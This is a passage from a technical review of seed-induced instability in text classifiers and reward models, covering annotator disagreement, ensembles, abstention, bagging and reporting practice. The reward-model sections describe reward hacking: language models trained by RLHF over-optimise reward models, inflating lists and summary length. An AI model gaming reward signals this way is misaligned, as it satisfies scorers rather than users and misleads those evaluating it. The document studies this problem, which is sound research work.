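Alies, Merdjanovska and Akbik (2025), in *Measuring Label Ambiguity in Subjective Tasks using Predictive Uncertainty Estimation*, measured the relationship on three datasets: GoEmotions (emotions in Reddit comments), Rotten Tomatoes (film reviews) and the Gab Hate Corpus (posts from the social network Gab). They fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet on majority votes. Each ensemble had five models with different seeds. For each text, they averaged the five models' probabilities and computed the entropy of the result:

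H = −Σ pⱼ log pⱼ

where pⱼ is the average probability of label j. Entropy is zero if one label gets all the probability and highest if all the labels are equally likely. They computed the same quantity from the annotators' votes and correlated the two. The table also includes a model trained on the full distribution of votes, which Alies and colleagues treat as an upper limit.

| Dataset | Single model | Five-model ensemble | Model trained on all the votes |
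|---|---|---|---|
| GoEmotions | 0.084 | 0.218 | 0.375 |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 0.081 | 0.212 | 0.290 |
| Gab Hate Corpus | 0.036 | 0.073 | 0.375 |

The ensembles did better than single models, but even a correlation of 0.218 means the ensemble's uncertainty accounts for less than 5% of the variance in annotator disagreement. When Alies and colleagues used the scores to identify ambiguous texts, ensembles were wrong 41.2% of the time, single models 43.6% and random guesses 51.4%. An ensemble may help a developer choose which texts to show to more annotators first, but it can't replace the annotators.

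These correlations may understate or overstate how closely disagreement between seeds matches disagreement between people. The texts had only about three to six annotators each on average, so the votes measure human disagreement imprecisely, which lowers any correlation. But the members of an ensemble differed in their number of training passes as well as their seed, so some of their disagreement may not come from the seed. Entropy also combines disagreement between models with the uncertainty of each one. If all five models give a comment a 50% chance of being toxic, entropy is at its maximum even though they agree perfectly.

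### Models with a separate output for each annotator

If a dataset records who gave each label, a model can learn the annotators' disagreement directly. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues tested three ways of doing this. The most successful uses one shared BERT network with a separate output layer for each annotator. Each output layer learns only from that annotator's labels, while the shared network learns from everyone's. For a new text, the model predicts how each annotator would label it and takes the majority vote.

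They trained it on the Gab Hate Corpus, in which 18 annotators had labelled 27,665 posts, with about three labels per post. It took 22.3 minutes to train, compared with 20.5 for an ordinary model trained on majority votes. Its F1 score for predicting the majority vote was 59.5, against 57.3 for the ordinary model.

The spread of the 18-output model's predictions was also a better guide to annotator disagreement than the ordinary model's confidence. A separate model trained to predict disagreement directly reached a correlation of 0.47, and the 18-output model did about equally well. These results aren't comparable with the 0.073 that Alies and colleagues report for ensembles on the same corpus, because they used a smaller selection with equal numbers of hateful and non-hateful posts. On the full corpus, even the ordinary model's confidence had a moderate correlation with disagreement.

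*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* compared a model trained on majority votes with two alternatives, one trained on the distribution of votes and one with a separate output for each annotator. Neither alternative was more accurate on disputed posts at the boundary between hateful and offensive. The model with separate outputs was better calibrated, meaning that its confidence matched its accuracy more closely, so it gave these posts suitably low confidence.

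Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues also found a hint that majority votes make training less stable. Over five repetitions on the Gab corpus, the F1 score had a standard deviation of 1.2 points for the model trained on majority votes and 0.2 for the model with 18 outputs. For recall, the standard deviations were 4.4 and 0.6. The researchers suggest that this is because majority voting adds noise to the labels and discards each annotator's consistency, but they say this explanation needs further investigation.

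Another possible explanation is that the final label from the model with 18 outputs is itself a vote, which may smooth out random differences between runs. Each repetition may also have divided the posts into training and test sets differently, so the seed may not be the only source of the spread. On GoEmotions, the model with separate outputs was less stable than the ordinary one for four of six emotions. It became more stable for five of the six only after the researchers removed annotators with 1,000 or fewer labels. Keeping annotators separate may therefore reduce instability only when each of them has labelled enough texts.

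## Reward models trained on the same human preferences

A reward model is trained on the choices of annotators, who see a prompt with two answers and pick the better one. From many such choices, it learns to give any single answer a score. Chatbot developers then select high-scoring answers or train a language model to produce them. Unlike a toxicity classifier, which labels comments that people have already written, a reward model influences which texts get written, so its errors affect the kind of text it scores next.

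### Learning from pairs of answers

Most reward models rely on the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952. It gives the probability that a person prefers answer y₂ to answer y₁ for a prompt x:

P(y₂ preferred to y₁) = σ( r(x, y₂) − r(x, y₁) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here r is the score from the reward model. Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of one point raises the chance to 73%, and a lead of two points raises it to 88%. If y⁺ is the answer that the annotator chose and y⁻ the one they rejected, the loss for that pair is

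L = −log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

The loss is 0.31 if the chosen answer scores one point higher than the rejected answer and 1.31 if it scores one point lower. As *RewardUQ* (2026) notes, this is the binary cross-entropy loss, the standard loss for a classifier with two labels. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the training as logistic regression on score differences.

A reward model is a classifier whose input is a pair of answers and whose label is "the first is better" or "the second is better". The label is subjective, since one annotator may prefer a short answer and another a thorough one. If 60% of annotators prefer one answer, the difference between the two answers' rewards that best fits their choices is log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41 points.

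The formula contains only the difference between two scores for the same prompt. Suppose model A gives two answers 2 and 1, and model B gives them 7 and 6. Both models predict that 73% of people will prefer the first answer, so they agree completely, although their raw scores are five points apart. In general, the loss stays the same if a model's scores change to

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + C(x)

where C(x) can be any number that depends only on the prompt. The labels can't determine this number, so every seed may produce a different one.

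This matters when a developer combines several models. If the developer uses the lowest of their scores, for instance, that score may always come from the model with the lowest constant. A common remedy is to add a small penalty, η(r(x, y⁺) + r(x, y⁻))², which pulls the sum of each pair's scores towards zero. Models A and B would then both move towards scores of 0.5 and −0.5.

### Twenty-five reward models per task

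The main study of seeds in reward models is *Helping or Herding?* by Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023). They pretrained T5, a Google language model, five times at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion weights). The pretraining seed determined the initial weights and the sample of pretraining text. They then fine-tuned each pretrained model on each task with five seeds, which gave 25 reward models per task and size.

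Human annotators had compared summaries of Reddit posts for one task and the helpfulness of a chatbot's replies for another. A third task, judging whether a summary is faithful to a news article, used labels for single texts, so its scores had no undetermined constant.

Accuracy varied little between seeds, with standard deviations between 0.3 and 1.2 percentage points. Two of the largest models for summaries, which each judged about 71.4% of the held-out comparisons correctly, could still disagree on up to 57% of them if they made their errors on different comparisons.

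Eisenstein and colleagues report how often two reward models pick the same answer from several new answers, but not how often the models disagree on the held-out comparisons. When there are only two answers, the pairwise disagreement rate is one minus the reported agreement rate.

| Task | Model size | Accuracy on held-out pairs | Disagreement, same pretraining seed | Disagreement, different pretraining seeds |
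|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 220 million | 65.8% ± 0.3 | 9.6% | 18.9% |
| Summaries | 770 million | 69.3% ± 0.7 | 11.4% | 22.0% |
| Summaries | 3 billion | 71.4% ± 0.8 | 14.1% | 21.9% |
| Helpfulness | 220 million | 66.7% ± 0.7 | 11.5% | 19.5% |
| Helpfulness | 770 million | 68.5% ± 0.4 | 12.6% | 19.0% |
| Helpfulness | 3 billion | 69.2% ± 0.6 | 14.0% | 18.8% |

These rates are well above the 8.3% for the ToxiGen classifiers, but two answers sampled from one language model are often about equally good, so reward models can easily rank them differently. The pretraining seed matters a lot here, as it did for BERT on the HANS examples. Larger models were more accurate but did not agree more. Disagreement between models with different pretraining seeds stayed at about a fifth, and disagreement between models with the same pretraining seed rose with size on both tasks.

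### Why choosing the best answer exposes disagreement

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n selection, in which a language model writes n answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees the highest-scoring one. Eisenstein and colleagues had other reward models score the selected answer. The table gives average scores for summaries with the largest reward models.

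| Answers to choose from (n) | Score from the model that chose | Score from models with the same pretraining seed | Score from models with other pretraining seeds | How often a model with another pretraining seed picks the same answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 100% |
| 2 | 1.31 | 1.25 | 1.16 | 78% |
| 4 | 1.78 | 1.66 | 1.51 | 62% |
| 16 | 2.45 | 2.26 | 2.02 | 40% |
| 64 | 2.88 | 2.63 | 2.35 | 26% |

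The reward model that chose an answer scores it higher than the others do, for a purely statistical reason. Its score can be treated as a part that all the reward models share plus an error of its own. For a randomly chosen answer, that error is as likely to be negative as positive. But an answer gets the highest of 64 scores partly because it is good and partly because the model's error raised its score. Another model doesn't make that error, so it gives the answer a lower score.

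A rough calculation reproduces the size of the effect. If the scores are normally distributed with a variance of 1, with 0.76 from the shared part and 0.24 from the model's own error, the best of 64 scores is on average about 2.34 above the mean. Of this, 1.78 comes from the shared part and 0.56 from the model's own error, so a second model would score the answer 0.56 lower. The measured gap at n = 64 was 0.53.

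The value of 0.76 comes from the table, where going from 1 answer to 64 raised the choosing model's score by 2.21 and the score from models with other pretraining seeds by 1.68, or 76% as much. The share is also 76% with 2, 4 and 16 answers. The gap therefore grows because selection gets stronger, and there is no sign that the models agree less about the highest-scoring answers. Scores from models with the same pretraining seed rose about 89% as much as the choosing model's, so testing a reward model against another one fine-tuned from the same network will make its choices look better than they are.

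Using larger reward models did not solve this problem either. At n = 64, 80% of the gain for the smallest reward models also appeared under models with other pretraining seeds, compared with 74% for the middle size and 76% for the largest.

### Training against a single reward model

Developers can also use the scores to train the language model itself, usually by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The program repeatedly generates answers, scores them, and adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. It maximises

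average score − λ × KL

where KL measures how far the language model's probabilities have moved from their starting point, and λ sets how heavily such movement is penalised.

Best-of-n selection can only pick from answers that the original language model would write, whereas RLHF can push the model towards answers that were very rare before and unlike anything the annotators compared. If a reward model has learned that slightly longer summaries tend to win, the language model gets a higher score by writing longer ones, and the next round of training starts from that longer style. The human labels provide little information about summaries that long, so the reward model's scores for them depend on how it happens to extrapolate.

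Eisenstein and colleagues measured this by taking new summaries every 2,000 training steps and checking how similarly pairs of reward models ranked them. Agreement fell as training went on, most of all when λ was small, and models with different pretraining seeds agreed less than models with the same one. The measure stays the same throughout and only the texts change, so these results are better evidence than the best-of-n results are that disagreement grows as texts move away from the training data.

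The language model can eventually get worse while its score keeps improving, which is called over-optimisation or reward hacking. To detect this, Eisenstein and colleagues used a separate, larger T5 reward model as a judge. When they trained against single reward models of the smallest size, the judge's average score for the summaries rose from −0.97 to −0.40 as they lowered λ from 0.5 to 0.1, then fell to −1.78 at a λ of 0.01. With the largest reward models, the judge's score was still rising at a λ of 0.01, where it reached 1.73. A larger reward model can therefore be optimised further before the summaries get worse, even though larger models with different seeds disagree as much as smaller ones.

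The judge was trained on the same human comparisons as the reward models, so it may have shared some of their errors. Evaluation with a second judge, a version of Google's PaLM 2 not trained on those comparisons, showed more over-optimisation.

### Ensembles and shared errors

If reward models make different errors, combining their scores should cancel out some of the errors. Eisenstein and colleagues built ensembles of five reward models, either with five pretraining seeds or with one pretraining seed and five fine-tuning seeds. The table gives results for summaries when the ensemble's score is the average of its members' scores. A "win" means that the larger T5 judge scored the selected summary above one from the original language model.

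| Scorer | Wins, best of 64, 220 million weights | Wins, best of 64, 3 billion weights | Judge's score after RLHF (λ = 0.01), 220 million weights | Judge's score after RLHF (λ = 0.01), 3 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 68.5% | 85.3% | −1.78 | 1.73 |
| Five fine-tuning seeds | 70.0% | 87.3% | −1.31 | 2.36 |
| Five pretraining seeds | 72.1% | 90.0% | −0.82 | 2.37 |

Ensembles that varied the fine-tuning seed and ensembles that varied the pretraining seed both beat single models, and varying the pretraining seed usually helped more. Taking the median or subtracting the standard deviation instead of averaging made little difference. The gains were smaller for helpfulness. The largest models won 77.9% of the time alone, 80.5% with five fine-tuning seeds and 81.6% with five pretraining seeds. Ensembles hardly helped on the faithfulness task.

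The ensembles failed wherever all their members made the same mistake. About 8% of the chatbot replies in the helpfulness data were lists, and lists were no more common among preferred replies than among rejected ones. After RLHF against an ensemble with five pretraining seeds, roughly half the replies were lists. Summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the original post. On the faithfulness task, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which makes false statements less likely but the summaries less useful.

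Eisenstein and colleagues trained a language model against each of the five reward models in the helpfulness ensemble separately. With three of them, the share of replies containing lists rose to about half. The other two may have learned to reward lists less strongly, but RLHF runs also vary randomly, so a single run with each reward model is weak evidence of this.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, give a mathematical account of why averaging has limits. Suppose J reward models have errors with variance s² and an average correlation of ρ. The variance of the error that remains after averaging is

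s² ( 1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J )

and the average disagreement, measured as the variance of the models' scores around their mean, is

s² (1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J

With s² = 1, ρ = 0.5 and five models, the remaining error variance is 0.6 and the disagreement is 0.4. Adding more models cannot bring the error variance below 0.5. If ρ is 0.9, the disagreement among five models is only 0.08, but the remaining error variance is 0.92. Low disagreement can therefore mean that the models share errors.

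Afrin and Shihab also prove that scores alone can't reveal shared errors. If every model gives lists one point too many, the scores are the same as if lists really were one point better. Only outside evidence, such as new human judgements, can distinguish the two cases. Shared errors also matter more when there are more candidate answers to choose from. Afrin and Shihab's upper limit on how much the selected answer is overrated grows with √(log K), where K is the number of candidates, so going from 4 candidates to 64 raises the limit by 73%. Each prompt's constant doesn't affect which answer wins, because it shifts all the scores for that prompt equally.

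### Ten scorers on one network

Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, compared ten reward models trained on the same set of about 50,000 preference pairs. They used each model to score the preferred answers in four parts of RewardBench, a collection of test comparisons, and computed the variance of the ten scores for each answer. The variances ranged from about 3 to 14, with a median of at least 3.8 in every part. A variance of 4 is a standard deviation of two points, and under the Bradley-Terry formula, an answer that leads another by two points has an 88% chance of being preferred.

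The undetermined constants alone could produce such a spread, so Banerjee and colleagues also computed the variance, across models, of the difference between the preferred and rejected answers' scores. Any constant cancels out of this difference. If the models differed only by constants, the variance would be zero for every pair, but the plotted variances were substantial.

The check rules out constants, but it doesn't show that the models would rank the answers differently. If one model scores the preferred answer one point higher than the alternative and another scores it five points higher, the variance of the difference across the two models is 8, yet both rank the same answer first. Banerjee and colleagues do not report how often the models' rankings differed.

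The ten models were also less independent than the paper's description suggests. Banerjee and colleagues first trained one complete reward model based on Gemma, a Google language model with 2 billion weights. They then added nine more output layers and trained all ten with the rest of the network frozen. Each layer is linear, so this stage is a logistic regression on fixed features. Because that is a convex problem, all ten layers would converge to the same solution if the training included weight decay and ran long enough.

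This training ran for only 2,060 steps at a learning rate of 0.00001. The optimiser typically moves a weight by no more than the learning rate at each step, so a weight could move by only about 0.02 in total, roughly the size of common random starting weights. The weight decay was far too weak to matter in that time. Much of the measured variance may therefore be left over from the starting weights, as in the two-cue example when training stops early. The result is a reason for caution about this low-compute kind of ensemble, but it is weak evidence of how much ten fully retrained reward models would differ.

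Banerjee and colleagues also used the ten scores in RLHF. They trained 80 copies of GPT-2, a small language model, on the average score, and another 80 with a KL penalty multiplied by the variance of the ten scores, so that the language model would change less where the scorers disagreed. A larger reward model scored 29% of the first group below the original GPT-2, compared with 5% of the second. The average quality of the two groups did not differ significantly. But if the variance was typically around 4 here too, the second group's penalty was also about four times as strong. Testing whether information about disagreement made the difference would require a comparison with a uniformly stronger penalty.

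### Newer and larger models

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) reports training an 8-billion-parameter reward model with LoRA under five seeds and testing it on the six categories of *RewardBench 2* (2025). The average score had a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points, but scores in single categories varied more, with standard deviations of 3.6 points for safety and 7.2 for "Ties", which tests how a model scores answers of similar quality. Five runs with the same seed varied by only 0.8 points on Ties, so hardware noise explains little of the spread.

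The repeated seed was unusual. Its safety score was 9 points above the five-seed average and its score for keeping to the topic was 5 points below, yet its overall score was within a point of the average. A developer who looked only at the overall score would consider the models interchangeable. This resembles the HANS results, though the categories are broad and don't identify the features each model uses. The test also doesn't count conflicting choices, so it can't show whether models of this size disagree less than T5 did.

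*Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) trained a classifier for unsafe prompts with three seeds on each of three datasets and found that F1 generally varied little. F1 measures overall performance, not how often classifiers trained with different seeds disagree on individual prompts.

Experiments with different base models suggest that pretraining shapes what a reward model learns. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, trained reward models from Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma on the same preferences with the same settings. They then had the reward models score every possible one-word answer to a prompt asking for "the greatest thing ever". The Llama models ranked words about individual achievement and freedom higher than the Gemma models did, while the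 Gemma models ranked words about love and relationships higher. The two language models already differed in the same way before any preference training.

These differences are systematic, unlike those between seeds, because Llama and Gemma differ in their data and design. *RewardBench 2* found that reward models tend to rank text from their own base model higher than other reward models do, whatever preference data they learned from. The experiments by Christian and colleagues suggest that more preference data can reduce the influence of pretraining. The gap between the Llama and Gemma models was large with 13,000 preference pairs and mostly closed with about 100,000, though a gap remained between both of them and models based on Alibaba's Qwen. Nobody seems to have tested whether more preference data also brings reward models with different pretraining seeds closer together.

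## Trials of ways to reduce or report the instability

The most direct remedy is to train several classifiers with different seeds and use the label that most of them give. How well this works for a particular text depends on how evenly the models divide. If a share p of all seeds would lead to the less common label, the chance that a majority of 11 models gives that label is

Σ C(11, k) pᵏ (1 − p)¹¹⁻ᵏ, for k from 6 to 11

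where C(11, k) is the number of ways to choose k models out of 11. Among the 35 toxicity classifiers that Gomez and colleagues trained on ToxiGen, a typical contested text had a minority of about 14%. If 15 of the 35 dissent, the minority is 43%.

| Share of seeds that give the minority label | Chance that one model gives it | Chance that a majority of 11 gives it | Chance that a majority of 101 gives it |
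|---|---|---|---|
| 14% | 14% | 0.18% | practically 0 |
| 43% | 43% | 31.7% | about 8% |

Voting among 11 models nearly removes the effect of the seed on a text where 14% of models dissent from the majority, but helps much less on one where 43% do. On the first text, two separately trained sets of 11 models would disagree 0.4% of the time, compared with 24% for two single models. On the second, voting would only reduce disagreement from 49% to 43%.

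A vote among models can't correct errors that they all share. McCoy and colleagues trained 100 BERT models, and all of them misclassified nearly all the passive sentences that contradict the word-overlap shortcut, so a vote among them would fail on those sentences too. Similarly, ensembles of reward models still gave lists higher scores because all their members did.

### Abstaining when the vote is close

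An ensemble can also abstain when its members disagree too much about a text. Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021), in *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, count the votes for the two most common labels and compute the probability that tosses of a fair coin would give a split at least as uneven. The ensemble gives the most common label if this probability is at most α, which they set to 0.05, and otherwise abstains. They prove that, for any input, the ensemble has at most an α chance of giving a label other than the one most seeds would give.

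With ten models, a split of 9 to 1 passes the test (a probability of 0.02) and a split of 8 to 2 fails it (0.11). With five models, no split can pass, because even a unanimous vote has a probability of 0.0625.

Black and colleagues tested ensembling on seven datasets, most about credit or medicine and two consisting of images. The random seed determined only the initial weights. For each tabular dataset, they trained 500 networks and randomly drew ensembles from them.

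| Models in the ensemble | Votes needed to answer | Abstentions, German Credit | Abstentions, other six datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | impossible | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 9 | 29.1% | 2.6–5.9% |
| 15 | 12 | 20.5% | 1.8–4.2% |
| 20 | 15 | 16.5% | 1.4–3.6% |

Single networks gave conflicting predictions for 57% of the German Credit test cases and for 4% to 10% of the cases in the other datasets. Selective ensembles, which can abstain, never gave conflicting predictions. On German Credit, which has only 800 examples, ensembles of 20 were 66.4% accurate if abstentions count as errors, compared with 74.7% for an ordinary vote. Selective ensembles of toxicity classifiers would probably also abstain on more than a few percent of texts, since about a third of the texts in the experiment by Gomez and colleagues were contested.

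The count of zero almost certainly leaves out cases where one ensemble gives a label and another abstains, which can be common. If 14% of seeds produce models that disagree with the majority on a text, an ensemble of ten abstains 42% of the time, so two such ensembles would treat the text differently about half the time. The choice of seeds therefore still affects whether the text gets a label, though no longer which label it gets. With 20 models, the abstention rate for this text falls to 5%.

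Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, instead have the ensemble abstain if self-consistency, the share of model pairs that agree about a case, is below a chosen threshold. With their usual 101 models and a threshold of 0.75, the ensemble makes a prediction if at most 14 models disagree with the majority. They train each model on a different resample of the training data, so the results include more than the effect of the seed.

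The two rules differ more as ensembles grow. Suppose 43% of seeds dissent from the majority label on a text. A selective ensemble of 20 models, as proposed by Black and colleagues, abstains on it 92% of the time, but one of 1,000 models nearly always answers, because with that many models it is clear which label has the majority. Under the rule of Cooper and colleagues, the ensemble keeps abstaining however many models it has, because the models still disagree. The selective ensemble therefore identifies the most common label reliably, while Cooper and colleagues don't use that label when too many models reject it. Their stricter rule better addresses the objection that a person's comment might have stayed up under another seed.

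Abstention can also leave many cases without a prediction. On COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether offenders will reoffend, almost half of the cases fell below the threshold when the models were random forests. On an income dataset, the forests' average error was 17%. After abstention, the error was 8% on the remaining cases and close to 40% on those set aside, so much of the improvement came from leaving out hard cases. The ensemble also abstained on 28% of men and 11% of women. Cooper and colleagues cut these rates to 5% and 2% by combining the models into groups before applying the threshold, but the error on the remaining cases rose to 14%.

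Someone still has to decide the cases that an ensemble sets aside. Human reviewers would find some of them easy. For example, 100 CamemBERT models split almost evenly on one French opinion excerpt, but all 42 human readers recognised it as opinion. If people also disagree about a comment and only one moderator reviews it, the decision may depend on who is on duty, much as the classifier's label depended on the seed.

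Ensembles don't provide one simple explanation either. Black and colleagues prove that two models can label every input identically and still have completely different gradients everywhere except close to the decision boundary. Many attribution methods rely on these gradients. On the German Credit dataset, two single models shared on average just over one of their five highest-scoring features. Averaging the attributions of an ensemble's members roughly doubled agreement on the main measures across the seven datasets.

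Such averages become more stable with size even if the members don't change. If the explanations of two single models have a correlation of r, the averages of two separate groups of k models have a correlation of about

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Bogaert and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.15 on French news text. For that text, averages over groups of 11 models would have a correlation of 0.66, and reaching 0.95 would take about 108 models per group. The average may not describe any of the models. If half of them depend on punctuation and the other half on the names of political actors, the average gives moderate scores to both.

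### Averaging over resampled training data

Many applications use a classifier's score and not just its label. Williams and Schuler (2026), in *Improving reproducibility by controlling random seed stability in machine learning based estimation*, define what it means for scores to be stable. A training method is seed-stable with tolerances ε and δ if, for every test input x and two random seeds s and s′,

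Pr( |f_s(x) − f_s′(x)| ≥ ε ) ≤ δ

For instance, if both tolerances are 0.1, changing the seed may move a score by 0.1 or more at most 10% of the time.

They achieve this by subbagging, a variant of bagging. A program draws a random part of the training data, such as two thirds of the examples, and trains a model on it with a new seed. It does this V times and averages the V scores. Williams and Schuler prove that the result is seed-stable if

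V ≥ (log(2k/δ) / ε²) × (4v² + 2ε/3)

where k is the number of test inputs and v² is the largest variance, over test inputs, of a single model's score across seeds and subsamples. The proof requires scores between 0 and 1 and independent draws of the seeds and subsamples. It makes no other assumption about the kind of model. Since the variance of a score between 0 and 1 can't exceed 0.25, a developer can always calculate a sufficient number of models in advance.

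For one test input and tolerances of 0.1, that number of subsamples is 320. Williams and Schuler tested it with a small neural network, 100 simulated training cases and 1,000 seeds. Without bagging, 75% of seed pairs gave the test input scores more than 0.1 apart, but with bagging over 320 subsamples, none did.

The guarantee requires many more models when the requirements are stricter. Covering 10,000 texts at once takes 1,302 models in the worst case, and reducing ε to 0.01 for a single text takes about 30,000. In practice, far fewer may be enough. If the standard deviation of a single model's score is 0.1, the formula gives 32 models for one text and tolerances of 0.1. Fine-tuning CamemBERT took Bogaert and colleagues about eight minutes per model, so training 320 models on two thirds of their articles would take a little over a day.

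The theorem applies to scores and doesn't guarantee that the labels will match. Averaged scores of 0.49 and 0.51 are well within the tolerance, but they fall on opposite sides of a threshold of 0.5. The theorem also treats the training data as fixed, so it doesn't limit how much the scores would change if the developer collected new examples or had new annotators label the data.

The argument works for any average of independent scores between 0 and 1, so it doesn't require resampling. A developer who only wants to remove the effect of the seed could train every model on all the data and average the scores. This would probably take fewer models, because the scores would vary only with the seed. Williams and Schuler use subsamples partly because their statistical estimates require each model to make predictions on cases it wasn't trained on.

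### Changing how the model trains

All these methods multiply the compute needed for training. An approach that needs less compute is to change the training so that different seeds lead to similar models, as weight decay does in the linear example with two cues. For fine-tuned language models, Bui and Wang aim only to prevent the failed runs in which a model learns almost nothing.

They trace these failures to conflicting gradients. In each batch, the examples that the model gets wrong push the weights in one direction, and those it gets right may push the other way. If the two nearly cancel, the model stops learning while it is still making many errors. In one failed run, the two gradients pointed in opposing directions in 90% of the training steps. The method therefore reduces the influence of correctly classified examples early in training:

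θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − (η/m)(G_W + γₜG_C), with γₜ = t/T

G_W and G_C are the summed gradients of the wrongly and correctly classified examples, m is the number of examples in the batch, and T is the total number of steps. Suppose G_W is 2 and G_C is −2 for some weight. In ordinary training, the two cancel and the weight doesn't move. With the new method, a quarter of the way through training, the combined gradient is 2 − 0.25 × 2 = 1.5, so the weight moves.

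Bui and Wang compared the method with ordinary fine-tuning on six language tasks, using ten seeds.

| Model and method | Average accuracy | Average standard deviation across seeds |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large, ordinary | 78.7% | 11.13 |
| RoBERTa-large, gradient scaling | 85.8% | 1.42 |
| RoBERTa-large, vote of nine ordinary models | 85.3% | 0.60 |
| Llama 3.2 (1 billion weights), ordinary | 77.7% | 2.41 |
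| Llama 3.2 (1 billion weights), gradient scaling | 80.0% | 2.16 |

A single RoBERTa model trained with gradient scaling was about as accurate as a vote of nine ordinary models and took about a ninth of the training time, but its accuracy still varied more than the vote's. The benefit was much smaller for Llama, whose ordinary runs were already fairly steady. On MultiRC, a reading comprehension test, the published averages imply that the standard deviation of Llama's accuracy rose from 0.8 to about 4.7 points, while its accuracy improved by about 5 points. Perhaps all the ordinary runs were stuck in a poor solution that some of the runs with gradient scaling escaped.

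Other changes to training reduced the instability less. Averaging weights saved at several times during a single run left RoBERTa with an average standard deviation of 7.8 points, because all the saved versions from a failed run perform badly. On COPA, LoRA and similar methods that train fewer weights reduced the spread, but some runs still failed.

Bui and Wang also prove that their method has a smaller upper bound on how far two runs can diverge, but a smaller bound doesn't by itself mean that the runs diverge less. More importantly, they measured only the spread of accuracy in their experiments. They didn't count conflicting predictions or test whether the successful runs rely on the same pattern. The 100 BERT models that differed so much on HANS were all successful runs, so preventing failures would not have made them alike.

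### A simpler model with a single solution

A developer can avoid instability across seeds by using a model whose training has only one solution. *Performance Consistency of Learning Methods for Information Retrieval Tasks* notes that the seed has a negligible effect on logistic regression and support vector machines once the training set is fixed. Random forests are an exception among the older methods because they choose examples and features at random.

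Bogaert and colleagues trained a logistic regression to separate news from opinion using 19 linguistic features, including the proportions of adjectives, verbs, numbers, quotation marks and first-person pronouns. Every run gave the same model, and therefore the same explanation for any article. Its accuracy was 88.9%, while the CamemBERT models ranged from 93.1% to 96.6%.

They then used CamemBERT to improve it. They took the words that scored highly in at least five of ten CamemBERT models and sorted them into groups by hand. The groups suggested nine new features, including the proportions of reporting verbs, verbs of thinking and discourse markers such as "in short". They tested the enriched model on articles from the broadcaster RTBF, the source of the training data, and on 1,000 articles from the newspaper *Le Soir*.

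| Model | Accuracy on RTBF | Accuracy on *Le Soir* |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, 19 features | 88.9% | 76.8% |
| Logistic regression, 28 features | 89.6% | 80.6% |
| Best CamemBERT model | 96.6% | 90.5% |

The gain on RTBF is not statistically significant. It may also be slightly overstated, because Bogaert and colleagues found the new features by analysing the same RTBF test articles. The 3.8-point gain on *Le Soir* doesn't have this problem, and it remains significant, though only just, when the missing factor of 2 in their formula is restored.

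The enriched model's training is deterministic, but its design still depends partly on random seeds. Ten CamemBERT models trained with other seeds might have highlighted different words and led to different features. The requirement that a word score highly in at least five models makes this less likely, but nobody has repeated the procedure with new seeds.

An explanation that stays the same across seeds may still describe a poor pattern. On the passage about a Socialist motion, the original regression relied mostly on quotation marks and verbs. These are reasonable signs of news, but opinion pieces can also quote people. The model's accuracy fell by 12 points between RTBF and *Le Soir*, compared with 6 for the best CamemBERT model, so some of what it learned was probably specific to RTBF. A logistic regression unaffected by the seed can still change considerably with a new sample of training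 data, as Miller and Blume's medical models did.

### Choosing a seed and reporting the spread

Another common practice is to train with many seeds and keep the model that does best on a validation set, a set of labelled examples reserved for such choices. Part of its lead over the average model is luck on those particular examples. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, the share of the lead that will carry over to new examples is about

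true variance between seeds / measured variance between seeds

Based on Jordan's estimates for BERT on a paraphrase task, this share is 7% for the base version and 86% for the large version, if the validation set is as noisy as Jordan's test set. A seed that seems 1.5 points better than average for the base version would really be about 0.1 points better. Choosing a seed is worthwhile for the large version, mainly because it avoids bad runs.

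Validation accuracy is also a poor guide to which pattern a model has learned. If a developer has a diagnostic set such as HANS, choosing the seed by its score on that set should help more, because BERT models' scores on HANS differed by far too much to be luck. This method would help only with the shortcuts that the set tests.

The number of seeds limits what a study can detect, and the table shows three consequences. The range for the standard deviation is a 95% confidence interval that assumes normally distributed scores.

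| Training runs | True standard deviation, if the measured one is 1 point | Chance of seeing no failed run, if one seed in ten fails | Chance of missing the conflict on a text where 14% of seeds dissent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.5 to 6.3 | 73% | 64% |
| 5 | 0.6 to 2.9 | 59% | 47% |
| 10 | 0.7 to 1.8 | 35% | 22% |
| 20 | 0.8 to 1.5 | 12% | 5% |
| 100 | 0.9 to 1.2 | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |

Three runs, a common choice for large models, therefore give a poor estimate of the spread, and even ten leave much uncertainty. *Persuasion Index* measured a standard deviation of 13.9 points over ten RoBERTa runs on one dataset, but the true value could plausibly be between about 10 and 25. For a classifier that makes decisions about individual texts, 20 runs seem a reasonable minimum if the developer has enough computing power. They would reveal most texts on which a sizeable minority of seeds give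 a different label, but would miss most of those on which only one seed in a hundred does.

Published results often contain too little information to judge this instability. Pecher and colleagues point out that changing only the seed can reverse the ranking of competing methods, and that an average over several runs can still mislead if the paper doesn't give their distribution. The first version of *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) recommends also reporting the consistency of individual predictions, and acknowledges that its own five seeds may be too few. Gomez and colleagues cite an earlier proposal by Marx and colleagues that developers report conflicting predictions just as they report test error.

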